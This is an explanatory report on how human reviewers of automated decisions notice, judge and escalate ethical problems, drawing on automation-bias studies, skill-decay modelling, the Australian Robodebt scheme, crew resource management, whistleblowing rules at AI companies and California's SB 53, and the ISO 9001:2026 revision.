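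Prégent and Grinbaum ran eleven of these pilots between April and October 2026, with 432 participants, 250 of them engineering students in a single pilot. Participants readily raised concerns but struggled to turn them into measures, so mapping concerns to measures became an explicit requirement. Reviewers tended to want dozens of measures at once, and the limit of eight forces them to set priorities. Beginners deferred to the most experienced person in the group or jumped to extreme conclusions, such as that nobody should build a system with any risk of bias.

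People noticed different issues first, depending on their profession. Those with a legal background quickly turned to privacy and discrimination, while many engineers started with robustness and safety. A reviewer who works alone has only one of these starting points, which is a good reason to train reviewers in groups that mix professions.

The pilots did not measure how much anyone learned. The facilitators collected informal feedback, and Prégent and Grinbaum leave to future work the question of whether the course helps people in the medium or long term. Participants also know from the start that the exercise contains ethical issues, whereas a reviewer at work gets no such hint and may have to notice one unfair letter after a hundred sound ones.

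Critics of ethics checklists object that no fixed set of questions can replace judgement, because what matters depends on context. They also worry that people who have ticked every box will believe they have met every requirement. Prégent and Grinbaum reply that their checklist is only meant to help people begin, and that the group has to debate which issues are serious. This is a fair defence of a checklist used in a training room, but a much weaker one when a reviewer works through 50 files a day with nobody to debate with.

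### The benefit refusal, step by step

Suppose the reviewer of the drafted refusal has taken the course. The checklist's questions about vulnerable people, discrimination and human control lead the reviewer to the missing words, the building without a lift, the missing appeal route, and the button that lets anyone approve a refusal without opening the file. The reviewer can deal with these problems before fixing a clumsy sentence in the second paragraph.

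Mapping these issues takes some judgement. The missing appeal route could come under transparency, because the woman does not know what she can do, or under accountability, because nobody has to answer to her. A clearer letter would be enough for transparency, but accountability also requires an official who must deal with her appeal.

The portfolio's measures are general. One, for instance, is that explanations should be "sufficient to support meaningful review, justification, or contestation". The reviewer has to turn them into things that this office could do:

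| Issue | Requirement | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| The draft omits "on a good day" | Technical robustness | Link each ground for refusal to the page it comes from |
| No lift at the assessment centre | Fairness | Offer a new appointment elsewhere, and check other missed appointments at that address |
| No reasons she can contest, no appeal route | Transparency and accountability | Give the evidence, the deadline and a named contact in the letter |
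| One click approves a refusal | Human oversight | Block approval until the reviewer has opened the linked pages |

Some of these measures conflict with other requirements. A letter that quotes the physiotherapist explains the decision well, but someone who shares the woman's home may open it. The office could name the document in the letter and give the details by phone. Preventing staff from approving refusals quickly will also make applicants wait longer, including some who urgently need money. The reviewer might accept that delay for refusals and let staff approve payments quickly, because a wrong refusal usually harms an applicant more than a wrong payment does. Another reviewer could disagree, so the reasons need to be in writing.

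A reviewer with 50 cases a day has nine minutes for each, which is too little time for anyone to do all this. In mock reviews, participants take the role of someone assessing a whole project, and the four steps suit that role better than approving letters. The benefits reviewer can correct this woman's letter, but only someone else can change the approval button or move the assessments to another building.

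### Whether warnings and practice change behaviour

A warning takes much less time than a three-hour course. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested two kinds of notice on 93 people, 90 percent of them full-time students, who acted as personnel managers. For each of two jobs, participants had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. The researchers planted three errors in each set. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement, and underrated one because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister".

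The experiment had a 3 × 2 design. One group got basic instructions. Another also read that similar systems make errors and that it was essential to check all relevant information. The third read that data protection law obliged them to verify the dashboard's assessment, and that they were responsible for the decision and would have to explain it afterwards. In each group, some participants saw a single matching score for every applicant, and others saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality.

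| Average per participant | Basic instructions | Error warning | Responsibility notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed profile pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Correct choices out of five, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Correct choices out of five, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Own rating of their decisions, out of 5 | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

People who had read the error warning opened more pages and rated their own decisions more highly, but they did not choose significantly better applicants. Kupfer and colleagues still recommend telling people about errors to improve decisions, which goes further than their results. However, participants in every group got more than four out of five right, so a small sample had little chance of showing an improvement.

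The warning was also vague. For the second job, checking increased most clearly in the transcripts of applicants' chatbot conversations, but the planted errors were visible in the professional profiles. A note that the dashboard overlooks some academic titles might have helped more, because people would have known how this system fails.

The responsibility notice had no significant effect on checking, as measured by recorded clicks, or on choices. Yet those who had read it agreed more strongly that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible, so an employer who relied on reviewers' own accounts would think the notice had worked. The format of the scores made no difference to the choices either.

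Seeing an automated aid fail in training seems to help reviewers more than a warning that it can fail, though the effect is narrow. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), had 24 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised the alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. All the students had heard that the aid could fail, but only half saw it miss two of ten faults during training. When it missed a fault in the test, 80 percent of the students who had only heard about failures did not notice in time, compared with 18 percent of those who had seen them. By the next missed fault the difference had almost gone, presumably because everyone had now seen the aid fail.

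Later in the test the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, a kind of error neither group had met in training. Seventy-four percent followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. About a fifth of those who followed it had looked at all the information needed to prove it wrong. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which students did practise with wrong diagnoses. Those students then checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch more closely for missed alarms.

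People apparently learn to distrust the particular function they have seen fail. If that holds for reviewers, the benefits office would have to train them with drafts that drop a qualification, drafts that rely on an accurate but unfair ground, and letters without an appeal route, because practice with one kind would do little to prepare them for the others. The evidence is thin, though, because each group had about a dozen students and the test took place in the same session as the training.

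However, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review that Manzey wrote with Raja Parasuraman, concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias in novices or experts. The spacecraft results are consistent with this, since practice reduced one kind of error but not the other. Failure practice is probably worth doing, but it will not eliminate automation bias.

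Ethics courses aim at a broader change, and the older evidence on them is discouraging. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Business Ethics Instruction* combined results from 25 programmes and found a minimal effect on ethical perceptions, behaviour or awareness. *A Meta-Analysis of Ethics Instruction Effectiveness in the Sciences* (2009) covered 26 evaluations and found a modest effect, which varied with content and teaching method. Later analyses of science courses found larger benefits and suggest that learners gain more from working out how they would handle a problem themselves than from discussing it in the abstract. This favours mock reviews over lectures, but an employer still can't tell from these results whether a reviewer who did well on the course will notice an unfair letter in a long queue.

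### What help on the screen adds

An employer could also put the missing knowledge on the reviewer's screen. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* with 48 Americans who had no expertise in parole. Participants made parole decisions under three conditions: unaided, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. The researchers adapted real criminal records so that each history appeared equally often with Black and white, male and female candidates. They simulated the recommendations and the charts, and balanced the recommendations so that they did not indicate the right answer.

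The main measure was the gap in a participant's accuracy between two groups of candidates. This gap shrank with each condition, and Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made people fairer. But participants also made more decisions in each successive condition, and that alone would shrink the gap.

| Condition | Decisions per person | Gap by ethnicity (points) | Gap by sex (points) | Gap from chance alone (points) |
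|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 26.6 | 24.5 | 27 |
| With AI recommendation | 16 | 16.7 | 17.2 | 19 |
| With recommendation and bias chart | 32 | 11.1 | 11.0 | 14 |

The last column gives the average gap for an unbiased participant who is right 60 percent of the time, roughly the real accuracy in all three conditions. Someone who judges only four Black and four white candidates will often do better on one group by luck, and because the study ignores the direction of each gap, chance gaps in opposite directions do not cancel out. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and report that the different numbers of decisions had no significant effect. Even so, the reported gaps follow the chance figures so closely that they are poor evidence for the charts.

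The study also reports that the share of parole refusals that were correct rose from 45 to 63 percent. This is hard to reconcile with an overall accuracy of about 60 percent throughout. Half of the candidates had reoffended, so any participant whose refusals were mostly wrong must also have been wrong in most of their decisions overall. Participants found the tool harder to use with the charts, which did not significantly change how often they agreed with the AI.

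The evidence is better on the effect of showing reviewers the AI's own answer. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters labelled items either unaided or with various kinds of AI help. When the AI was wrong, seeing its evidence, reasoning and judgement together roughly halved the odds of a correct label compared with no help. Raters whose AI help included no judgement, or only a judgement, did not do significantly worse than unaided raters.

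*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) similarly found, on 122 difficult items, that seeing the AI's top two answers helped people when the AI was right but gave them no meaningful gain when it was wrong. This pattern did not appear when people instead answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the AI's answer. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, written reasoning from the AI made people more likely to follow it when it was wrong, while highlighting within the text had no notable effect.

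For the benefits office, these results favour a screen that opens with the physiotherapist's note and asks how far the woman can walk on most days. The drafted refusal would appear only after the reviewer had answered. Reviewers would get through fewer files and would need enough subject knowledge to answer without help.

### Losing the ability to review

None of the experiments on warnings, failure practice or parole tested people again weeks or months later, so they don't show how long any benefit lasts. An office can also lose the skill it already has. The older officials in the invented office learned to judge refusals by writing them. If software drafts every letter, a new official never has to work out from 30 pages what an applicant can do, and once the older officials retire, the office may have nobody who can tell that a draft is wrong.

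Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, explain why a sensible employer might let reviewers' skills decline. One of them is an economist and the other works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The better an automated checker is, the fewer extra errors a skilled person catches while it is working, and the less the employer gains from keeping people skilled. In their numerical illustration, an organisation with a very good checker detects 99.3 percent of errors, compared with 86.8 percent for one with a weaker checker. But the first organisation keeps up no routine practice, so when its checker first breaks down, its staff detect only 21.5 percent of errors, compared with 75 percent at the other organisation.

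These figures come from a model, and nobody has measured them in a workplace. The argument also assumes that skilled people and the checker can substitute for each other. Some tools make expertise more valuable, and improving those tools need not reduce training.

A promise to retrain people after a breakdown does not solve the problem, because training takes time to work. Suppose that new training counts only from the fourth month and that staff lose 10 percent of their ability each month. Their ability will then shrink three times before help arrives, so the office needs about 37 percent more than the minimum at the start:

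$$1.372 \times 0.9^3 \approx 1$$

Staff can make up for some of the loss by lowering their reporting threshold. In Gan and Gan's illustration, if the organisation accepts false alarms on 20 percent of sound cases instead of 5 percent, the share of errors its staff detect in the first period of the breakdown rises from 21.5 to 50.6 percent.

The closest real evidence is from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. Gan and Gan cite a study at several medical centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors working without the AI found adenomas in 28.4 percent of examinations before it was introduced and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between patients or in doctors' effort may explain part of the drop.

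Pilots who rely on automation keep their manual control better than the thinking skills that manual flying requires, which is a concern for reviewers because their job is to think about documents. In a test of 126 airline pilots, recent practice predicted the quality of a manually flown approach better than total flight experience did. If reviewing is similar, an official with 20 years' experience could lose the skill almost as easily as anyone else.

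Some American regulators therefore require a minimum amount of practice. An airline pilot must have made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. A nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts per quarter, and one who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to normal duty.

The benefits office could do something similar by having each reviewer decide two of the day's 50 cases without the AI's draft. If each took half an hour, the reviewer would have about eight minutes instead of nine for each of the other 48. The reviewer would then compare each decision with the AI's draft and discuss any difference with an experienced colleague, because practice without feedback can make bad habits worse. New officials would need many more such cases, but some could be simulated. Gan and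 Gan point out that in medical education, simulation with deliberate practice has outperformed traditional clinical training for specific skills.

It is uncertain whether this would also preserve ethical judgement, since the evidence is about finding growths and flying aircraft. But it is plausible, because an official who has to explain in their own words why a woman gets no money after missing an appointment she could not reach is more likely to think about the stairs than one who only has to click "approve".

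## How a reviewer's concern becomes a challenge and reaches someone who can act

A reviewer who has noticed an ethical problem and judged it correctly still has to tell someone who has the power and the will to fix it. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, officials objected to the method before the scheme began, while it ran, and after a tribunal had ruled against the method, but the government kept using it until November 2019.

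### The objections to Robodebt

The Department of Human Services, which paid welfare benefits, took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the 26 fortnights of the year. It then compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight.

Suppose someone earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefit for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The annual total is $13,000, an average of $500 a fortnight, so the software counts $500 of unreported income in each of the 13 fortnights on benefit. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned (a simplified rule), the department will demand $3,250 that the person never owed, unless they can disprove the debt with payslips that may be years old.

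When the department analysed the method in 2014, just over 95 percent of the debts differed from the amounts staff had calculated by hand. This figure comes from the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), which condenses the findings of the public inquiry into the scheme and lets readers follow individual objections.

| When | Who objected | To whom | What happened |
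|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Officials at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law | Human Services, in meetings without minutes | Human Services went on developing the proposal |
| January 2015 | Managers at Social Services, in writing | Human Services | Human Services took the word "averaging" out of a draft for the minister |
| 2016–2017 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer | Her supervisor, a help desk, two directors, then the head of Human Services | The method stayed, and she retired |
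| January 2017 | The acting head of Human Services, who asked for legal advice | The department's own officials | The permanent head stopped the request |
| March 2017 | A tribunal, which found averaging unlawful | Human Services | The department did not appeal, and did not apply the ruling to other cases |
| 2018 | Kristin Lumley, an assistant director at Social Services | Her managers | A law firm gave draft advice, which nobody finalised |

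The January 2015 objection went to the people whose proposal it criticised. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, sent it to two colleagues with the instruction "DO NOT FORWARD". Their reply did not answer the legal point, and the draft Withnell then produced no longer mentioned averaging or the need for a new law. The minister later signed a version that did mention new legislation, but that March a cabinet committee approved a proposal claiming that the department would not change how it assessed income. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Withnell had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading officials at Social Services.

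Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, was one of the objectors in January 2015. Two years later the Ombudsman, an independent watchdog, investigated the scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Wilson intentionally misled him and classed this as serious corrupt conduct. It cleared the other four people whom the inquiry had referred to it. Wilson's earlier objection evidently did not ensure that she would object again. By 2017 the old legal advice presumably embarrassed her department, because it showed that officials had known about the problem from the start.

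Taylor's concern came from the files. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) quotes her as writing that the department was asking staff "to ignore evidence that no debt exists". In January 2017 the head of Human Services, Kathryn Campbell, assured all staff by email that the department had not changed how it calculated debts. Taylor replied that someone was misleading her. The Canberra Times reports that senior officials then met Taylor and told her they were considering her suggestions, but by July she had retired, convinced that nothing would change. The scheme affected at least 430,000 people.

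### Why people keep a concern to themselves

Taylor was unusually persistent. Many people who see a problem say nothing, and the Robodebt evidence contains several reasons for this.

Rank was one obstacle to raising concerns. In a 2015 pilot, about 60 percent of the people the department tried to contact did not respond, far more than it had assumed. Staff drafted a brief on the results for Campbell, but Withnell decided not to send it to her. The inquiry thought one possible reason was fear of giving her bad news. Senior people could be just as reluctant. The inquiry inferred that the department's chief lawyer did not recommend independent legal advice because she knew her superiors did not want it.

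Savings targets made bad news less welcome. The government had budgeted for $4.77 billion in savings, so anyone who questioned the method was also questioning the budget. The scheme eventually saved about $406 million and cost $971 million.

Some staff feared for their jobs. Several wrote to the inquiry anonymously because they were afraid of repercussions (Johnson, 2023), and their union told The Canberra Times that managers had threatened some who complained. The inquiry did not assume that the staff who came forward were typical, and people with bad experiences are more likely to write in.

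Others had no way to be sure they were right. InDaily's *Centrelink staffer and client last two witnesses at robodebt royal commission* (2023) reports that Luke Baker, who reviewed disputed decisions, told the inquiry that the debts arrived without an explanation and that staff got no training in how to review them. Lumley asked for outside legal advice to settle her doubts, but her department at first refused. An organisation can keep a reviewer in doubt indefinitely if it demands proof before it will listen and then withholds the means of getting it.

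Employees outside the Australian civil service give similar reasons. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and most had at some point kept an important concern from their boss. Their most common reason was fear of being seen as negative, and some expected that speaking up would make no difference. Forty interviews cannot show how common silence is, but they suggest that banning formal punishment would solve only part of the problem, because a reviewer may worry more about being seen as a constant complainer than about being dismissed.

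### Whether a safe team is enough

Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School has done the best-known research on speaking up. Her paper *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999) defines psychological safety as a shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risk-taking, such as admitting a mistake or questioning a decision. Among the 51 teams she studied at a manufacturing company, those with more psychological safety were more likely to ask for feedback and discuss errors, and teams that did this more tended to perform better. The study was observational, so success may also have made some teams feel safer.

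In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Edmondson compared medication errors in eight hospital units and found higher recorded error rates in units with better leadership and working relationships. She attributed this to nurses in those units being more willing to report errors. Eight units is a very small sample, but the study gives employers who count objections a sensible reason not to assume that the software has become worse when a review team starts to report more problems after getting a better manager.

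How far Edmondson's findings apply to people who review software's outputs depends on whether those reviewers form a team. Six benefits officials who share an office and a supervisor are fairly close to the groups she studied. A contractor who approves outputs alone at home, and deals with the employer only through a queue, has no team in which to feel safe raising a concern.

Safety within a team also does little to influence a decision-maker outside it. Taylor was willing to write to the head of her department, but she got no reply that dealt with her point.

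Psychological safety does not make people ethical either. Matthew Pearsall and Aleksander Ellis, in *Thick as Thieves* (2011), found that student teams inclined to judge actions by their results were more likely to cheat when psychological safety was high, presumably because members felt free to suggest it. Members of a review team who feel comfortable together could likewise agree to skip the attachments.

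### What pilots learned to say

Aviation has gone further than most industries in training junior people to challenge senior ones. In December 1978 a United Airlines crew circled near Portland, Oregon, while dealing with a landing-gear problem, until the aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. The other crew members had mentioned the fuel but did not make the captain understand how urgent the situation was. NASA held a workshop on such failures in 1979, and airlines then developed crew resource management, which trains crews to share information, question decisions and divide up work.

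Junior crew members often know something is wrong but say so too gently. In *Say It Again, Sam!* (1999), Ute Fischer and Judith Orasanu found that captains tended to give commands when they wanted a colleague to correct a problem, while first officers tended to hint. A busy captain can easily miss a hint. Graded challenges help because the speaker knows in advance what to say if the first attempt fails. The pilot and psychologist Robert Besco proposed one version in the 1990s, with four steps: probe, alert, challenge and emergency. The wording below is invented.

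| Step | First officer to captain | Reviewer to the person in charge of a hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | "How much fuel will we have when we land?" | "Why does the score fall when someone has a gap in employment?" |
| Alert | "If we stay here, we'll run out." | "The tool is marking people down for parental leave." |
| Challenge | "We need to turn for the airport now." | "We should hold these rejections until someone has checked." |
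| Emergency | "Turn now, or I'm taking control." | "I'm holding the rejections, and I've told your director." |

There is good evidence that this kind of training changes how crews behave, but much weaker evidence that it prevents accidents. *Team Training in the Skies* (Eduardo Salas and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 58 studies. Participants generally liked the training, learned from it and worked together better in simulators, but the studies could not establish an effect on safety. Crashes are so rare that an airline would need many years of data to detect an effect, during which its aircraft and procedures would also change.

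Both the wording and the practice transfer fairly easily to reviewers. A trainer can play an impatient manager who dismisses the reviewer's first two attempts, so that the reviewer has to make the third.

The cockpit has other advantages over an office. A first officer who speaks up is also protecting their own life, whereas a reviewer who objects is protecting a stranger, at some disadvantage to themselves. The captain sits within arm's reach and can respond in seconds. With software, the person who chose the scoring rule may work for another company, and firm language is no use if it only goes into a comments box. A reviewer also needs permission to take the last step. If the screen offers only "approve" and "return to queue", someone else will eventually approve the rejection.

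### Blame without control

Many organisations make the reviewer answerable for a decision without giving them that permission. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes the result. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. This protects the system and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

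One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which much of the blame fell on the operators. A valve had stuck open, but the light in the control room showed only that the system had told the valve to close. The operators made mistakes, partly because of what someone else had put on the panel. A reviewer who approves a refusal based on a summary that left out "on a good day" is in much the same position. Elish argues from a handful of cases, so she explains how misplaced blame arises but does not measure how often.

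Gaube and colleagues describe oversight that gives people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm". Responsibility alone had no significant effect on checking in the hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, and there are two reasons to expect it to weaken reviewers' challenges.

A reviewer who reports a fault may also be reporting their own earlier approvals. Someone might sign 200 refusals and then discover that the software has been misreading a form since March. If the employer treats each signature as a personal guarantee, the reviewer's safest course is to say nothing. The Robodebt inquiry gave a similar explanation for events in 2018, when a new head of department asked whether the scheme was lawful and the chief lawyer assured her superior that the legal position was strong. In the inquiry's account, candid advice would have raised the question of why she had not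 given it in 2017.

Reviewers who expect blame also have reason to escalate every doubtful case, whether or not anyone can act on it. That shifts responsibility to a colleague without improving the decision.

In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, Dan Leiva, who advises companies on AI, says a reviewer needs the authority to stop a process without a penalty, since otherwise nobody will stop it. This is a consultant's opinion, not a research finding, but an employer can check whether people who stopped the workflow later got worse performance reviews, because other reviewers will notice if they did.

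In Robodebt, formal blame fell on senior officials rather than frontline staff. The New Daily (2024) reported that the public service commissioner found 12 breaches of conduct by Campbell, including failing to respond properly to whistleblowers and creating a culture that prevented scrutiny. Those findings came years after compliance staff had taken calls from desperate people about debts the staff could not explain.

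### A route for one concern

An employer can write down in advance where reviewers should send a concern and what happens to it. In one invented case, a hiring tool gives an applicant for a payroll job 57 points, and the pass mark is 60. The tool lists an 11-month employment gap among its reasons. The reviewer sees from the CV that the applicant was on maternity leave.

1. **Pause the case.** The reviewer holds the rejection letter, so the applicant stays in the process and loses nothing while someone checks. The reviewer can do this without asking a manager.
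2. **Record the reason.** Two sentences are enough: the tool took points off for a gap that was maternity leave, and the job does not require unbroken employment. The reviewer attaches the score and the page of the CV, and notes what is still uncertain, such as how many points the gap cost.
3. **Correct the single output.** The reviewer assesses the applicant on the job's actual requirements and invites her to an interview. She does not have to wait for the employer to repair the tool.
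4. **Ask whether other cases share the fault.** An analyst searches the last three months and finds 48 rejections that mention an employment gap. In 30 of them the gap was parental leave, and 27 of those 30 applicants were women. Without the deduction, 19 of the 30 would have passed.
5. **Send it to a named owner outside the production line.** The head of recruitment has a target for filling vacancies quickly, so the concern goes to the head of employment standards, who has no such target and has the authority to switch off the deduction.
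6. **Set a deadline.** The owner has two working days to decide whether to switch off the deduction for now, and 15 to decide on a permanent change. If the first deadline passes without an answer, the deduction goes off automatically.
7. **Report back.** The reviewer learns what the owner decided and why. The employer writes to the 19 applicants and offers them an interview or, if someone else already has the job, an explanation and a place in the next round.

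A conscientious reviewer might well take the first three steps unprompted, so writing the route down is mainly useful for the last four.

The deadline needs a default action that takes effect if nobody responds, because delay usually has consequences. Social Services received the law firm's draft on Robodebt in August 2018. Lumley prompted her managers about it in September and December, but nothing happened, and people went on receiving unlawful demands for more than another year. The department faced no consequence for failing to respond. If recovery had stopped automatically until someone dealt with the advice, the managers would have had a strong reason to read it.

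The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they have not, and that they generally not pursue a debt while the person is disputing it. It also recommended better ways for front-line staff to give feedback and a process for managers to respond to it. A three-month limit may suit legal advice, but a hiring tool could reject hundreds of people in that time.

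Putting the owner outside the production line does not guarantee independence. The Ombudsman was outside both departments, but he still gave substantial weight to a letter from the head of Social Services saying that the scheme met legal requirements, which the head had not checked. An owner who relies on the production line's summary of the problem can make the same mistake, so the owner in the hiring case should be able to open the 48 files.

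Reviewers also need a second route for cases where the owner is the problem. In the hiring example, the reviewer could go to the compliance officer, a trade union or a discrimination regulator. Russell Ayres, an academic who used to work at Social Services, suggested to The Canberra Times that junior staff attend senior meetings, because their presence would make it harder for officials to drift into serving only the minister's interests. This is untested, but it would take little effort, and it would have put someone like Taylor in meetings with the people who were assuring one another that nothing had changed.

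### When reviewers escalate too much

Every escalation takes up the scarce time of the person who must look into it. Suppose that ten reviewers handle 50 cases a day each, and that the owner needs 45 minutes to look into a concern. If reviewers escalate 2 percent of cases, the owner gets ten concerns a day, which fill a 7.5-hour working day. If they escalate 4 percent, the backlog grows by ten concerns a day. After 20 working days it reaches 200, and a new concern waits another 20 working days for an answer. The owner can then no longer meet a two-day deadline, and a serious case of discrimination may be waiting behind a hundred complaints about typing errors.

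If the tool's deductions switch off whenever a deadline passes, a backlog will also disable parts of the system that work well. Such a default is therefore safe only while the owner can meet the deadlines.

Employers can reduce the load without telling reviewers to object less. Many escalations have the same cause, so an assistant can group them. If those 20 daily concerns come from five faults, the owner then investigates five things, and the number of complaints about each one helps to show how far it has spread. Reviewers can also correct isolated slips themselves and escalate only when a fault has recurred, when they lack the authority to fix it, or when the harm would be serious or hard to undo. But a reviewer who sees few cases may mistake the first sign of a pattern for an isolated slip, so someone should check the corrections for repeats every week or so.

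A pause can also harm the applicant. Holding a rejection letter for two days does little harm, but holding a benefit payment may leave someone without food. The escalation route should let reviewers pause only the steps that would hurt the applicant. In a benefits office, that would usually mean paying now and investigating afterwards.

Scoring reviewers on how many of their concerns turn out to be justified would be a bad way to control the volume. They would soon learn to raise only the concerns they were certain about, and ethical problems are seldom certain at first. It is better to measure how long concerns wait and how many get a reasoned answer, because both depend on the owner.

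### Channels at AI companies

People who test and review AI models at the companies that build them can face the same difficulties, with more money at stake. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing employees either sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the terms. In October 2024 it published its *Raising Concerns Policy*, which gives employees several internal channels, including an anonymous hotline, and prohibits retaliation. In the October 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised a process for staff to report breaches of that policy anonymously.

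Publishing a whistleblowing policy lets outsiders compare it with what the company does, but for some time few companies published theirs. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, rated seven developers in its *AI Safety Index* of July 2025 and found that only OpenAI had published its full policy.

California has since turned part of this into law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. As enacted, it forbids these companies to stop certain employees from reporting a danger or to punish those who do. This covers reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate.

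Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an internal channel for raising concerns anonymously. They must give the person who raised a concern monthly updates on the investigation and the company's response, and inform officers and directors at least quarterly. This resembles the last step of the hiring example, although the Act sets no deadline for the company to fix the problem.

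The Act's protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This excludes most other staff and the outside contractors who review many of the outputs. The report must also concern either a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

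A model that marks down parents returning from leave falls far below that threshold. An employee in California who reported it would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects people who reasonably believe they are disclosing a breach of the law, including discrimination law. If the reviewer thinks the scoring is lawful but unfair, neither statute offers much protection, and the reviewer depends on whatever route the employer has set up for raising concerns.

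## What standards and laws now expect of reviewers and their employers

Whistleblower laws protect some reviewers after they have objected. Other rules, most of them new or under revision in 2026, cover who may review, what reviewers must know and what they may change. Most of these rules require competence or authority, but they seldom mention time for review, and hardly any oblige employers to check whether their reviewers catch anything.

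### How quality culture entered ISO 9001

ISO 9001 is a voluntary standard for managing quality. Organisations pay a certification body to audit them against it, often because their customers want to see a certificate. DIN, the German standards institute, counts more than a million certifications in 189 countries. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the current edition on 16 September 2026, and certified organisations have until September 2029 to adopt it.

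The final draft of ISO 9001, ISO's *Quality management systems* (2026), lists twelve ways in which top management must show leadership, including "promoting quality culture and ethical behaviour" (clause 5.1.1, item i). The certification body LRQA reported in its *ISO 9001 revision update* that the technical content would not change before publication. *ISO 9001:2026*, from the American standards institute ANSI, gives the same account of the published edition, with culture and ethics covered under leadership, staff awareness and the working environment. Clause 7.3, on awareness, adds both to what people working under the organisation's control must know about, and those people should include contractors who review outputs from home.

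During drafting, ISO revised the note that explains the new item. Mills (2026), in *Upcoming Changes in ISO 9001*, quotes an earlier version in which culture and ethics show in "shared values, attitudes, and established practices". The final draft has "practices and actions" instead. The note is not a requirement, but the new wording points auditors towards what people do.

Management has to promote a quality culture, but a company could comply with speeches and posters while its reviewers approve 500 files a day. Awareness is also a modest demand, since a reviewer can know the official culture without taking it seriously. LRQA's *ISO 9001:2026*, a guide to the earlier draft, describes clause 7.3 as a call to promote quality culture, whereas Mills found that the clause mentioned the topic without adding a requirement.

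The standard also leaves unclear who must be treated ethically. It defines 23 terms, but not "quality culture" or "ethical behaviour". According to SGS's *Clause 5.1 in ISO 9001:2026* (2026), the companion vocabulary, ISO 9000:2026, defines quality culture as the shared values, beliefs, ethics, attitudes and observed behaviours that support an organisation's quality objectives. Those objectives concern products and services for customers, and a rejected job applicant is not a customer. The applicant could count as an "interested party", a term that covers anyone affected by a decision, but the organisation decides which interested parties are relevant and which of their requirements it will address. An employer could therefore apparently leave rejected applicants out of its quality system and still hold a valid certificate.

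### What an auditor can check

Auditors disagree about what evidence the new clause calls for. Mills, an auditor since 1996, thinks organisations need no new documents and should simply explain how their existing system helps people do honest work. SGS, a certification company, looks for four kinds of evidence: how leaders chose between quality and shipping deadlines, whether an operator can stop the line for a defect, minutes of management meetings that discuss culture and ethics, and records showing that staff understand the culture. TÜV SÜD (2026), another certifier, considers credible, lasting practice more important than extra documents. All three have a commercial interest, since SGS and TÜV SÜD sell audits and Mills writes for a company that sells quality management software.

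SGS's list works well for a review step. An auditor can look for a day when a reviewer stopped the hiring tool. A stoppage that delayed 200 appointments, for example, would be hard to fake. The auditor can then find out who restarted the tool and why, and check whether the head of recruitment relaxed that month's target for filling vacancies.

A reviewer who sees a problem and says nothing leaves no such record. In late 2014, Robodebt officials raised their objections in meetings without minutes, so an auditor relying on minutes would have concluded that nobody had objected.

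Interviews can fill some of the gap. Ligarski (2025), in *Opportunities and Threats Related to Quality Auditing in Organizations*, writes that a well-run audit can assess the awareness and commitment of top managers, middle managers and selected employees. But the auditor meets only the employees who are selected. Suppose managers have quietly told 5 of an employer's 50 reviewers to approve everything above a certain score. An auditor who interviews five reviewers at random has a 58 percent chance of meeting none of those five, and any the auditor does meet must be willing to talk. Ligarski, who has studied certified organisations in Poland for many years, also finds that some get less useful information from their audits over time.

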